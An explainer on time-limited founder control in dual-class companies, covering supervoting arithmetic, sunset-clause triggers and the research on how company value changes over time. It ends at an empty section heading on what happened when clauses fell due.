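# Time-limited founder control and whether promises to give up power are kept

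## Founder control and the promise to end it

Time-limited founder control is an arrangement in which an organisation's founders hold the deciding power over it for an initial period and promise that this power will end at a stated date or event. The best-documented examples come from companies that sell shares to the public, because the promise is usually written in a legal document and anyone can check later whether the founders kept it. Governments and people who run companies developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made similar promises.

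### Money and votes

A share normally gives its owner a right to money and a vote. The owner gets part of any dividend, and part of the price if someone buys the whole company. At shareholders' meetings, the owners vote to elect the board of directors and to approve or reject steps such as a merger. In most companies every share carries one vote, so a person with 20% of the shares has 20% of the votes.

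A company with a dual-class structure issues two or more classes of shares that carry the same claim on money but different numbers of votes. The founders keep supervoting shares, most often with ten votes each, and the public buys ordinary shares with one vote or none. SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, followed this pattern. According to The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026), each Class B share had ten votes, each Class A share had one, and Elon Musk owned most of Class B.

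If a company has 100 million shares, its founder might hold 20 million with ten votes each, while the public holds 80 million with one vote each. The founder would then have 200 million of the 280 million votes, or 71%, with only 20% of the equity (ownership measured by its claim on the company's money). The public shareholders could not outvote the founder, even though they own 80% of the company.

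Founders often sell shares as the years pass, and supervoting shares generally turn into ordinary ones when they do. The founder's votes shrink much more slowly than the founder's stake:

| Founder's shares (of 100 million) | Votes at ten per share | Votes after all shares become equal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 71.4% | 20% |
| 15 million | 63.8% | 15% |
| 10 million | 52.6% | 10% |
| 9.1 million | just over 50% | 9.1% |
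| 5 million | 34.5% | 5% |

Suppose a founder holds a fraction *f* of a company's shares with *r* votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share. The founder has a majority of the votes when *rf* > 1 − *f*, which rearranges to *f* > 1/(*r* + 1). With ten votes per share, the threshold is one eleventh of the equity, or 9.1%. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel 2019) gives the same figure for a company of 1,000 shares, in which 91 supervoting shares carry 910 votes and the other 909 shares carry 909. With two votes per share, the founder needs more than a third of the equity. With twenty, the ratio that Lyft and Pinterest chose, 4.8% is enough.

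Unification converts all share classes into one class with equal votes, which removes this advantage in a single step. A founder who has sold down to the threshold drops from a bare majority of the votes to 9.1%. The founder still owns the same fraction of the company and, if the conversion is automatic, is not paid for the lost votes.

Some companies separate ownership from votes even more sharply. Ford's charter (the document that sets out the rights of each class of share) gives the founding family 40% of the votes regardless of how much equity it owns, and by early 2015 it owned 1.78%. Snap sold the public shares with no votes. Its two founders each held about 18% of the equity after the listing, and the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that they could sell down to 1.4% each and still control the company. Bebchuk and Kastiel also examined 122 controlled dual-class companies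 in a broad index of US shares. At over 80% of them, the rules would let the controller (the person or group whose votes decide most shareholder questions) keep control with less than a tenth of the equity.

### Why for a time, and why not for ever

Larry Page and Sergey Brin argued for founder control when Google went public in 2004. Page wrote in the *Founders' IPO Letter* that outside pressure tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly forecasts. Google wanted the freedom to fund, for example, a project with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. Shares with ten votes each would leave Page, Brin and chief executive Eric Schmidt with 37.6% of the votes, and the executives and directors as a group with 61.4%. Page told new investors that they would share fully in the company's economic future but have little say in its strategy.

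The legal scholars Goshen and Hamdani later made a more general form of this argument in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. They start from a founder who believes in a plan but cannot prove its worth to investors in advance. Once the money is spent and there are still no results, investors may start to doubt the plan or the founder. If they hold the votes, they can stop the plan or dismiss the founder. Control protects the founder from this, but investors also have reason to want votes, so that they can stop a founder who is wasting or taking their money.

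Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019, revised 2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, argue that founder control also encourages effort. Much of what a founder builds is useful only inside that one company, so once the work is done, shareholders with votes could remove the founder and keep the results. A founder who foresees this will put in less work to begin with. AI companies in particular may have another motive. Berger, Fisch and Solomon (2023), in *Extending Dual Class Stock*, give the example of an AI company that wants to develop a new technology without putting power over it up for sale to the highest bidder.

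Most of these reasons look weaker after ten or fifteen years. By then the plan has either worked or failed, and investors no longer have to take it on trust. (A founder may have a second plan, of course, and Page's letter asked for a long-term bet on the team rather than on any one project.)

Robert Jackson, then a new commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, argued against permanent control in a speech at the UC Berkeley law school, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018). He granted that dual-class shares can help for a defined period early in a company's life, because they shield founders from short-term pressure. But he objected to dual-class shares with no end date, because they require investors to trust the founder and then the founder's children and grandchildren, who may inherit the votes without the vision. He called the holders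 "corporate royalty". "In America, we don't inherit power, and we don't hold power forever," he said, as reported in IR Impact's *SEC's Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018).

Jackson and his staff also studied 157 companies that had gone public with dual-class shares over the previous 15 years, 71 with an end date or similar limit and 86 without. Seven or more years after listing, the companies without a limit traded at a significant discount to the others. The analysis was preliminary, and founders who accept a limit may differ in other ways from founders who refuse one, so the gap does not prove that the limit raised the companies' value.

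Bebchuk and Kastiel's main objection is that a founder with a small stake can gain from decisions that hurt the company. A founder at the 9.1% threshold bears only 9.1% of any fall in the company's value. Suppose a project would reduce that value by $100 million but bring the founder $10 million in private benefits of control, meaning gains that the other shareholders do not share. The founder would lose $9.1 million on the shares, come out $900,000 ahead overall, and have the votes to approve the project.

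The evidence on company value fits, though imperfectly, the idea that control helps a company early on and does more harm later. Kim and colleagues compared US companies that switched from one share class to two between 1971 and 2022 with companies that kept a single class. In the year of the switch, Tobin's q, a standard measure of a company's market value relative to its assets, rose by 0.21 more at the companies that switched. Ten years later, the gain was essentially gone. Investors also reacted better to switches by younger companies. When a company no more than 12 years old announced a switch, its share price rose by an average of 2.9% beyond what market movements would explain. For older companies, the average was 3.5 percentage points lower, or slightly below zero.

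The evidence is less settled on how a company's value changes when the extra votes disappear. Jackson's staff found that value rose at the few companies that dropped the structure voluntarily. Kim and colleagues, who identified about 350 unifications, found that it fell at first and then recovered. They also warn that a founder who expects to lose control on a known date has less reason to invest effort in the company. Fisch and Solomon (2019) argue in *The Problem of Sunsets* that a fixed date is arbitrary. The more serious problems may arise when a founder sells most of the equity or passes the votes to someone else, and either can happen at any time.

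Studies of share returns offer little evidence on whether founder control should have an end date. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found that dual-class companies listed since 1980 trailed the market by an average of 6.7% over their first three years, against 22.0% for single-class companies. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) found that among companies listed since 2011, dual-class companies did worse on average, and 79% of them fell more than 70% from their peak at some point, against 50% of single-class companies. Both sets of figures combine dual-class companies with and without an end date. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found the research still inconclusive on whether dual-class shares add value. The case for an end date therefore rests more on the argument about incentives and on Jackson's principle than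 on conclusive data.

### How common dual-class listings are

For most of its modern history, the New York Stock Exchange refused to list dual-class companies, whose shares carry unequal votes. It gave way after the takeover battles of the 1980s, when executives who feared losing their companies lobbied for looser rules. Ritter counted one dual-class company among 71 US initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in 1980. In 2025 he counted 37 among 90, or 41%, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. That share was up sharply from 22% in 2024 and above the previous high of 33% in 2021. Adams and Ferreira, using their own database, put the 2025 share at about 35%. The exact figure depends on which listings are counted, but the share has risen either way.

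The structure is much rarer among all listed companies, because most went public when few founders asked for it. Governance Intelligence puts the share at 8% of the Russell 3000, an index of large and small US companies. The companies that have it are often big, though, and MSCI expects SpaceX's listing to be the first in a new wave of very large founder-controlled listings.

It is not entirely clear why founders ask for votes in particular. A common explanation is that private investors now have so much money to offer that founders can delay a listing and dictate its terms. Hannes and Libson (2026), in *The Dual-Class Stock Revolution*, accept that founders have gained bargaining power but ask why they use it to get control when they could demand a larger share of the profits. Whatever the reason, founders evidently value control highly, which directly affects how readily they will give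 it up.

### Sunset clauses and other promises

A sunset clause is a charter provision that turns supervoting shares into ordinary shares at a stated date or event. The trigger may be an anniversary of the listing, a fall in the founder's stake, or the founder's death or departure. The shares then convert automatically, without the founder having to agree again.

Jackson urged the stock exchanges to consider listing standards aimed at perpetual dual-class shares, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, petitioned them to require conversion within seven years. *Voting on Voting Rights* (Escott, McCullagh and Davis) records that ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms advising shareholders on how to vote, also generally treat a seven-year limit as acceptable. Despite this pressure, the founders of a US company still largely decide whether its charter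 will contain a sunset clause.

A "sunset commitment" is any promise, legally binding or not, that concentrated control will end at a stated date or event. Every sunset clause is a sunset commitment, but many sunset commitments take other forms. A founder may sign a contract with fellow investors or announce an intention in public, and a government may promise to hand over a territory by a certain year. A court may have no means to enforce a founder's public statement.

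Such a commitment can end in four ways:

1. It is kept on time. The date or event arrives, and control ends as promised. Berger and colleagues mention Yelp and Evo Payments among the companies where sunset clauses took effect.
2. Control ends early, because the controller gives up the extra votes before the promise requires it.
3. The controller obtains an extension, a change that keeps control in place beyond the date or event first promised. Jeff Green, the founder of the advertising technology company The Trade Desk, negotiated one, and a Delaware court let it stand in 2022.
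4. The controller formally keeps the promise while control survives by another route. The supervoting shares convert on schedule, and the same person still decides.

A shareholder can control a company without a majority of the votes, since many small shareholders never act together. A guest on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance gave 30% of the shares as an example of a stake that brings effective control, even in a company with a single class of shares. A founder who owned that much would lose the supervoting shares at the sunset but might keep control. Counting the sunset clauses that took effect can therefore overstate how many founders gave up power.

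The same question now applies to developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's founders were already negotiating over temporary control in 2017, and more recent proposals ask AGI developers to bind themselves in advance to distribute the power it brings. If a developer made such a promise today, would it give up control when the date came, and what could outsiders do if it refused?

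## Why control becomes harder to give up over time

Time inconsistency arises when someone benefits from making a promise but no longer benefits from keeping it when the time comes. A founder about to list a company may gain from promising to give up control in ten years, because investors who believe the promise will pay more for the shares. Ten years later, the founder already has the money and would gain little by keeping the promise, but would lose the benefits of control. Investors who expect this will put little trust in the promise unless something stronger than the founder's word backs it.

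Shareholders have a similar problem. They might promise a hard-working founder a secure position, but have reason to break that promise once the work is done. Supervoting shares protect the founder from this, but they also let the founder stay long after the original reasons for control have gone. Kim and colleagues' mathematical model of this trade-off helps explain why the wish to keep control can grow over time.

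### Effort and diversion

The company in the model has a single founder, who decides at the start how much effort, *x*, to put into work that is useful only inside that company. Outsiders cannot observe the effort or write a contract about it. It determines the company's cash flow in every later year *t*:

yₜ = x·e^(gt)

Here *g* is the growth rate, and twice the effort gives twice the cash flow in every year. Before the company pays dividends, the founder diverts a share of the cash flow:

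bₜ = φ(1 − e^(−τt))

Diversion here includes not only money but also loss-making projects that the founder enjoys and unpleasant decisions that the founder avoids. The diverted share starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling, φ, at speed τ. The rise reflects the assumption that founders become more entrenched the longer they hold office.

The table uses illustrative values (φ = 0.2, τ = 0.1, *g* = 0.1 and *x* = 1), not estimates for any real company. The last column is the total the founder would still divert after that year, discounted at 15% a year.

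| Year | Cash flow | Share diverted | Amount diverted | Value of all later diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.9% | 0.02 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 2.01 | 10.1% | 0.20 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 12.6% | 0.34 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 7.39 | 17.3% | 1.28 | 28.2 |

From year 1 to year 20, the amount the founder diverts grows about 61-fold, because the diverted share rises about ninefold and the cash flow grows nearly sevenfold. Even if the founder never took a larger share, the growth in cash flow alone would make control much more valuable.

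Now suppose the founder sells some shares at the start and keeps 20% of the company, and that a dollar diverted from the company is worth 50 cents to the founder. Diversion wastes half of each dollar, but the founder still prefers it because the same dollar paid as a dividend would bring the founder only 20 cents. Once the founder has put in the effort, the other shareholders need nothing more from the founder and would rather have a new manager who diverts nothing. In a company with one share class, they dismiss the founder at once. A founder who foresees this works only to increase the value of the 20% stake.

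Write *s* for the founder's stake, γ for the value to the founder of a diverted dollar, *D* for the discounted value of all future cash flow per unit of effort, and *B* for the part of *D* that the founder will divert. Effort has a cost of ½κx², so each extra unit is more expensive than the last. The founder chooses the *x* that maximises

x[sD + (γ − s)B] − ½κx²

and the best choice is

x = [sD + (γ − s)B]/κ.

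With a discount rate *r* of 15%, *D* is 1/(r − g) = 20. *B* is zero if shareholders can dismiss the founder. Under permanent control, it is φ[1/(r − g) − 1/(r − g + τ)], or about 2.67. The expression in square brackets is 0.2 × 20 = 4 if shareholders can dismiss the founder, and 4 + 0.3 × 2.67 = 4.8 under permanent control. Permanent control raises effort by 20% because it protects the founder's future diversion.

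The other shareholders gain from the extra effort and lose from the diversion. At the start, future diversion takes 13.3% of the company's discounted value, so the shares are worth 1.2 × 0.867 = 1.04 times those of an identical company with one share class. By about year 7, future diversion takes a sixth of the value, and the premium is gone because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. By year 20, the founder-controlled company is worth about 3% less than the single-class company. Different parameter values would change when the premium disappears, and with φ above 0.5 there would be no premium even at the start.

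The founder's own position changes more. For every dollar that can no longer be diverted, a founder who gives up control loses 50 cents of benefit and gets back 20 cents through their shares, a net loss of 30 cents. On the figures above, giving up control would cost the founder 0.8 at the start, 2.0 at year 7 and 8.5 at year 20. The founder in this model never gives up control voluntarily, but would lose about ten times as much by doing so at year 20 as at the start.

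The other shareholders could in principle buy the founder out, since they own 80% of the company and would gain 80 cents for each dollar the founder stopped diverting. But an automatic conversion under a sunset clause pays the founder nothing, so a founder nearing the date has good reason to seek an extension.

### Does control really become more valuable?

This model depends heavily on the assumption that private benefits grow with time. Kim and colleagues tested it at companies whose supervoting and ordinary shares are both publicly traded. The difference in price between the two gives some indication of what the votes are worth. They measured this voting premium as the price of one vote relative to the price of a share's claim on cash, and found that it averaged 5.1%.

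Kim and colleagues then sorted 1,182 yearly observations from 114 companies, covering 1980 to 2022, into four groups by years since listing. Comparing each company with itself at different ages, they found that the voting premium was 4.8 percentage points higher in the third age group than in the youngest, and 9.6 points higher in the oldest. These increases are large relative to the average premium of 5.1%, but the estimate for the oldest group is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 18 points. The 114 companies are also only a tenth of the 1,151 in the full dataset. The premium can also be high because investors expect a takeover battle, which the researchers could adjust for only approximately.

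A second sign comes from how companies invest when business is poor, when a founder attached to what the company has built may be slow to shrink it. Among companies with sales growth in the lowest fifth, older single-class companies invested less when investors saw poorer opportunities for them, but dual-class companies more than 12 years past their listing hardly adjusted their investment. Younger dual-class companies behaved much like their single-class counterparts. Reluctance to cut spending is a rather indirect measure of private benefits, but it also appears in older companies, where the model predicts most of the diversion.

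### What happens to company value

If founder control helps a company early but does more harm later, the company's value should rise when its founder gains extra votes and then decline. Kim and colleagues looked for this pattern in Tobin's q, which they calculated as the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the book value of its capital.

Their difference-in-differences method takes the change in q at companies that switched to two share classes and subtracts the change over the same years at companies that kept one. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rising stock market. It works only if q would otherwise have moved in parallel in the two groups, as it did in the five years before the switch.

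Average valuation rose by 0.21 in the year of the switch, roughly a ninth of its starting level of about 1.8. The gain lasted about five years. Over the following six years, valuation fell by 0.37, more than the first-year rise. The statistical evidence is strong for the decline but weaker for the initial rise. When Kim and colleagues compared each switching company with one close match, the average gain over the first four years shrank from 0.19 to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant.

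Kim and colleagues also used the New York Stock Exchange's ban on dual-class shares, which lasted until 1986. The American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq had no such ban, so when takeover fears spread in the early 1980s, only founders of companies listed there could use these shares to get more votes. The study compared 22 companies that recapitalised on those two exchanges with similar companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Between five and eleven quarters after recapitalising, q had risen by about 0.28 more at the companies that did so. This supports the early gain, but the sample is small and the comparison ends too soon to show any later decline.

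Most founders of dual-class companies get their extra votes at the IPO, so the years after a listing are a more typical test. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) paired 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with 563 single-class companies. The companies in each pair were in the same industry, listed within two years of each other, and were similar in size and profitability. At the end of the listing year, average q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the single-class companies, a premium of 14%. Five years later the premium had disappeared, and from about the seventh year dual-class companies traded at a discount.

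The crossing point in the worked example is also in the seventh year, but the example uses illustrative values, so the match is not evidence. In two of three further checks by Cremers and colleagues, the discount appeared only nine or more years after the IPO. An average of this kind is also a poor guide to when any one founder stops being useful.

The early premium came mainly from companies whose founders still held a top position and were 49 or younger at the IPO. In the first six years, these companies had a q about 0.57 higher than single-class companies without a founder in a top position. By years seven and eight, their q had fallen by 1.13 relative to that group, roughly twice the original premium. Cremers and colleagues suggest that young founders have the most to offer while their plans are unfinished. They also discuss, and do not rule out, the possibility that investors were too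 enthusiastic about young founders at the IPO.

The two teams disagree about what happens when control ends. Cremers and colleagues found that average q rose by 0.14 in the year of a unification. Kim and colleagues found that q fell relative to companies that stayed dual-class, with the drop reaching 0.67 in the fourth to seventh years. But Kim and colleagues also found that when companies more than 12 years past their listing announced a unification, their shares beat the market by about 4.9 percentage points over the surrounding week, while younger companies' shares did not beat it.

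The studies probably disagree in part because they make different comparisons. Cremers and colleagues measured the change from one year-end to the next at the unifying companies, whereas Kim and colleagues followed companies for more than a decade and compared them with a fairly small group that never unified. The announcement figures cover only 61 unifications. This evidence does not justify concluding that ending founder control reliably raises or lowers a company's value.

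### A smaller stake gives less reason to let go

Control becomes harder to give up both because its private benefits grow and because founders sell shares. A founder who gives up control bears the whole loss of private benefits but receives only a fraction of any increase in the company's value, and that fraction shrinks as the founder sells shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection to small stakes rests on the same arithmetic.

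Let *f* be the founder's fraction of the equity, *G* the gain in company value from unification, and *P* the value of control to the founder. The founder gains from giving up control only if *fG* > *P*. Suppose unification would add $1 billion to the company's value, and control is worth $150 million to the founder. With 20% of the equity, the founder gains $200 million on the shares and should agree. With 10%, the gain is only $100 million, and the founder should refuse, even though *G* and *P* are the same. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each needs about 9.1% of the equity for a majority of the votes. At that stake, *G* would have to be more than 11 times *P*.

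At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 12% of the equity, which is enough to lock in his control, according to Bebchuk and Kastiel in an interview with The Voice of Corporate Governance. If unification made Meta more valuable, about 88 cents of every dollar gained would go to other shareholders. A founder in that position would benefit from unification only if the total gain were more than eight times the private value of control.

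Cremers and colleagues found that the average stake of founders who held top positions at the IPO fell from 30.9% to 22.7% in about five years, among companies they could follow for the full period. Across dual-class companies, the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity grew from 14.7 percentage points at the end of the IPO year to 22.7 points eight years after the IPO. Some of that increase reflects which companies survived. At 251 companies with complete records for the first five years, the gap grew less, from 17.8 to 20.4 points.

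By the seventh and eighth years, q had fallen by about 0.5 more at companies where the gap had widened than at comparable single-class companies. Where the gap had not widened, the extra fall was about 0.2, which could be due to chance. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument fairly well, although a founder who expects trouble may sell shares before it comes, which would produce the same association.

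The timing of voluntary unifications also fits this pattern. Cremers and colleagues found that dual-class companies were most likely to unify four to six years after the IPO and less likely to do so afterwards. This decline does not prove that individual founders change their minds, because the founders most willing to share power may unify early, leaving companies whose founders never intended to. But waiting for founders to volunteer still becomes less promising as companies age.

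### Does control cause the pattern?

Control itself could cause the rise and fall in value, which would make it a treatment effect. But because founders choose whether to have dual-class shares and investors choose whether to accept them, it could also be a selection effect, meaning that companies with these shares were different from the start and would have followed the same path without them.

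Kim and colleagues used their model to work out what kind of selection could produce an early premium followed by a discount, varying one company characteristic at a time, such as growth, the founder's stake or the cost of effort. Only a difference in τ, the speed at which founders become entrenched, could produce this pattern. Founders of dual-class companies would have to become entrenched more slowly than other founders. They would then divert less, and because future diversion is part of the reward for effort in this model, they would also put in less effort. By contrast, a treatment effect implies more effort and more diversion at dual-class companies.

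Kim and colleagues measured effort by patents that later patents cite. Eight to eleven years after recapitalising, companies were 12.7 percentage points more likely to have such patents than expected from a comparison with single-class companies. The increase came mainly from companies that began to produce cited patents, with little sign that existing innovators produced more. Cited patents declined after companies unified their share classes, though this estimate has a wider margin of error. Together with the rising voting premium and the investment results, these findings favour a treatment effect.

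The industry results are mixed. If control works by protecting investments that are useful only in one company, it should matter most where equipment and workers are hard to move. In such industries q rose by 0.34 in the first four years after recapitalisation, compared with 0.03 in the others. But the increase in cited patents did not follow the same pattern, and in later years it was clearer in industries where resources move more easily.

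The finding on innovation reversed between versions of the research, which is another reason for caution. *Sticking around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019), which used data up to 2015, found that innovation slowed more at dual-class companies as they aged. The 2026 version found that cited patents increased faster after the IPO at dual-class companies. Kim and colleagues point out that a standard patent database omits a disproportionate number of dual-class companies, and they filled the gap with US patent office records. The added records may explain some of the reversal. Even so, the patent evidence depends more on how researchers assemble the data than the valuation evidence appears to.

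The test also leaves out some kinds of selection. The model varies one company characteristic at a time, but real companies differ in several at once. A founder might also secure extra votes just before a productive period that outsiders cannot yet see. Value and patents would then rise together after years of moving in parallel with other companies, even though control caused neither increase. Cremers and colleagues looked for signs of better prospects at dual-class companies and found none. Sales at these companies grew by an average of 41.9% a year in the first three years, against 39.9% at the matched companies. They still warn that companies with high valuations may choose dual-class shares or have more power to insist on them.

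The evidence supports a treatment effect better than the particular kind of selection that Kim and colleagues tested, but it does not show that all of the early premium comes from founder effort. The argument about the founder's incentives at the end of the period is stronger, because it requires only that the founder values control and would get a small share of any gain from unification.

### The cost of setting a date

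The model can also show how much a sunset clause might reduce the founder's effort. Kim and colleagues allow for a clause that lets shareholders dismiss the founder after *n* years. The founder then counts only diversion before year *n*. With the illustrative values used above, permanent control raises effort by 20%. A founder with seven years of control would put in only 2.4% more effort than one with no secure control. Ten years would add 4%, and twenty years 9.5%. An early date removes most of the reward, which comes in the distant future, when the company is large and the founder takes a bigger share.

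There is some indirect evidence for this cost. Kim and colleagues compared unifications at companies with and without sunset clauses. After unification, q fell at companies without a clause but barely changed at those with one. Kim and colleagues suggest that founders with a clause had less incentive to begin with, so ending their control removed little. It seems at least as natural that investors already knew control was due to end and the share price reflected this. The comparison measures company value, so it cannot show how hard the founders worked.

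The model probably overstates the drawback. In it, the founder decides how hard to work only once, at the beginning, and shareholders dismiss the founder as soon as they can. Real founders can often keep their jobs by continuing to do well. Kim and colleagues found that a founder or controlling family member left top management around the time of unification in only 15% of the cases they studied. Some of the other companies may no longer have had a founder in top management, but unification does not usually force the founder out. Founders may also want to finish what they started, and a sunset clause does not necessarily prevent that.

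The researchers' advice has changed along with their results. In 2019 Kim and Michaely favoured either an expiry date or a regular vote by ordinary shareholders, for instance every seven years. By 2026 Kim and colleagues no longer thought the case for sunset clauses was clear-cut. Cremers and colleagues support a shareholder vote, but no earlier than seven years after the IPO.

A later date for giving up control preserves more of the founder's incentive to work, but it also makes the promise harder to keep. In the worked example, with effort held constant, a founder who gives up control at year 20 loses about four times as much as one who gives it up at year 7.

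## The clauses that end founder control, and how often they take effect

A sunset clause's chance of ending founder control depends mostly on its trigger. A clause with a calendar date can take effect without the founder's cooperation, but one tied to the founder's shareholding may never take effect, because the founder may never sell. Winden (2018), in *Sunrise, Sunset*, counted the triggers in the charters of 139 US companies with dual-class shares. Many charters contain more than one, so the counts overlap.

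| Trigger | Companies (of 139) | Who can put it off | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 25 | Nobody, unless the charter changes | Distant dates and exceptions |
| Dilution of the supervoting shares | 48 | Holders who do not sell, and a board that issues few new shares | Low thresholds |
| Sale of the founder's stake | 19 | The founder | The founder keeps just enough shares |
| Transfer to someone else | About 90 | The holder | Exemptions for family and trusts |
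| Death or incapacity | 48 | Nobody, though the holder may pass the shares on first | Exemptions for shares already passed on |
| Departure from office | 3 | The founder | The founder keeps a board seat |

Winden concluded that 74 of the 139 companies, or 53%, had no effective clause. Some had no clause at all, and others had thresholds or exemptions so generous that the clause would hardly ever apply. The share without an effective clause was 80% among companies that listed before 2000 and 40% among later ones.

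### Fixed dates

A fixed-date clause converts the supervoting shares on an anniversary of the listing. The terms in Winden's survey ran from five to 28 years. Seven years was the most common choice until 2017, when several newly listed companies chose ten. Of the companies that listed before 2010, 3% had a fixed date, compared with 35% of those that listed from 2010 to 2017. Early examples include the cosmetics company Helene Curtis, which adopted a five-year limit, subject to review, in the 1980s.

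A founder needs a charter change to postpone the date when control ends, unless the charter already extends control for those who keep their shares. At the drug company Ironwood, the supervoting shares would end after eight years only if they had by then shrunk to a small enough part of the total. Otherwise they would last for 28 years. At RingCentral, a business communications company, the seven-year date did not apply to a holder who still had at least half of their original supervoting shares. Holders determined to keep control could therefore do so by not selling, which investors would be unlikely to expect when a charter sets a fixed date.

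A clause with a distant date may also never take effect. Kim and Michaely followed dual-class companies that were still in a standard database of listed companies three years after going public. By year 13, 12% of them had dropped out of the database, and by year 25, 45% had. Many companies with a 20-year clause will therefore have failed or been sold before it applies. A sale also ends the founder's control, but the founder largely chooses the time and price.

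### Clauses that depend on shareholdings

A dilution clause takes effect when the supervoting shares fall below a set percentage of all shares. The threshold was 10% at just over half of the 48 companies with such a clause.

A company moves towards the threshold when holders convert supervoting shares into ordinary ones to sell them, and when it issues new ordinary shares to pay employees, buy other businesses or raise money. A founder can slow this down by keeping their own shares and steering the board away from issuing more. But early investors often hold supervoting shares too, and their sales count towards the threshold even if the founder sells nothing.

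When supervoting shares carry ten votes each, a 10% threshold ends majority control only slightly sooner than dilution alone would, at 9.1%. Without the threshold, though, supervoting shares that made up only 5% of the total would still carry about a third of the votes, which can be enough to decide most questions in practice. The same threshold removes more power where supervoting shares carry twenty votes each, because at 10% of the total they still hold 69% of the votes.

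Unlike a dilution clause, a clause triggered by the sale of the founder's stake depends on how many of the original supervoting shares remain, so issuing ordinary shares doesn't affect it. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and its founder owns 20 million of them, each with ten votes. The company then issues 110 million ordinary shares to buy a competitor. The founder has sold nothing, but now owns 9.5% of the 210 million shares and has 51% of the votes. A dilution clause with a 10% threshold would convert the supervoting shares, reducing the founder to 9.5% of the votes, but a clause that applies once the founder has sold half of the original 20 million would not take effect.

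The thresholds for such sales vary widely. Ford set its threshold at 47.5% of the supervoting shares then outstanding, while the property company Forest City set its at less than 1%. Six companies in Winden's survey set theirs as a percentage of what the founder or controller had owned at the listing, ranging from 50% down to zero. At zero, the founder can sell all but one share without triggering the clause.

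Kim and Michaely object to both kinds of threshold because they depend on choices made by the people who would lose power. This is truer of clauses about the founder's own sales than of dilution clauses, which other holders or the company's need for new capital can also trigger. A dilution clause took effect at Yelp, the review website. Its charter had a seven-year date and a 10% dilution threshold, and the company crossed the threshold in 2016, about four and a half years after listing.

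### Transfer, death and departure

A transfer clause converts supervoting shares when they pass to someone the charter does not allow to hold them. It prevents a founder from selling control to a stranger and can also prevent heirs from receiving it. When Google listed in 2004, its charter barred the founders from transferring supervoting shares to family members. According to Winden, Google's listing appears to have changed common practice. Roughly three in five companies that listed earlier let holders transfer these shares freely, compared with one in six of those that listed later.

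Many charters still have wide exemptions. Twenty-five companies allowed transfers only within the founding family, which blocks a sale to outsiders but permits the inheritance of power that Jackson criticised. Thirty-two companies exempted shares that the holder moves into a trust or another person's name while keeping the right to vote and sell them, which is often simple estate planning. A transfer clause cannot limit how long a founder stays in control if the founder never gives up the votes.

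Death clauses became much more common as technology companies adopted dual-class shares. Winden found them at 5% of the companies that listed in the twentieth century, 22% of those that listed in the 2000s, and 57% of those that listed from 2010 to 2017. Most convert only the dead holder's shares, often nine months after the death if the holder was a founder. At eight companies, the founder's death would end the whole dual-class structure. Workday's supervoting shares, by contrast, remain until nine months after its last surviving founder dies.

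Some of these clauses do not cover the shares that matter most. Several exclude shares the holder transferred before dying. At the games company Zynga, founder Mark Pincus's clause did not cover shares he had already transferred to people or trusts allowed to hold them. At the health data company Inovalon, the clause covered only supervoting shares acquired after the listing, so it excluded the ones that gave the founder and early funds control. Even a clause without these gaps may not take effect for decades if the founder is young.

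Only three companies had clauses ending supervoting rights when the founder left office. At the investment bank Moelis, Kenneth Moelis would lose his extra votes if the firm ended his contract because he no longer gave the firm most of his working time, or if a court convicted him of certain serious crimes. At the car sales website CarGurus and the investment firm Hamilton Lane, the dual-class structure would end if the founders voluntarily gave up every job and board seat, so a founder who retired as chief executive but stayed on the board would keep the extra votes. Dismissal is also an uncertain trigger, because a founder with a majority of the votes can usually elect the board that would make that decision.

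Facebook, now Meta, nearly adopted both a death clause and a departure clause. In 2016 it proposed to convert the supervoting shares three years after Mark Zuckerberg's death, or if he resigned from senior office or lost it for serious misconduct. But the same package would have created non-voting shares, which would have let him sell much of his stake and keep control. Facebook withdrew the whole package in 2017 after shareholders sued.

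### How common fixed dates are

Sunset clauses have spread quickly, but those with short fixed dates remain rare. According to ISS Corporate Solutions' *Dual Class Share Structures*, the share of smaller dual-class companies in the Russell 3000 with some kind of sunset clause rose from 31% in 2015 to 68% in 2022. Only about one in ten of these clauses took effect within seven years of the listing, and none of those in the S&P 1500, an index of mostly larger US companies, did.

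ISS Corporate Solutions also found that most clauses in the smaller companies depended on the founder leaving a management or board position. This contrasts sharply with the three companies in Winden's survey. Lawyers may have changed their standard wording since then, and the two studies cover different companies and may classify clauses differently. If ISS Corporate Solutions is right, much of the growth has come from a trigger with no time limit.

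In 2025, Minerva Analytics, a firm that advises investors on voting, published newer counts for 259 US companies with dual-class shares, which Jenkins (2025) quotes in *Dual Class*. Almost four fifths had at least one sunset clause, and 120 had a dilution clause. The total given for clauses with fixed dates is 24 companies, but the breakdown lists six with a limit of seven years or less and "the remaining 28" with limits of eight to 50 years, which makes 34.

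The groups of six and 28 add up to 34, not 24, so either the total or the size of the second group is wrong. Fixed dates cover 13% of the 259 companies if the total should be 34, and 9% if the second group should be 18. Either way, six companies have short limits, which is just over 2%. Neela (2025), in *Minerva DCSS Briefing Selected Highlights*, notes that Minerva has had a voting policy since 2024 to identify US dual-class companies without a limit of seven years or less. On these figures, the policy would identify nearly all of them.

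### What happened when the clauses fell due

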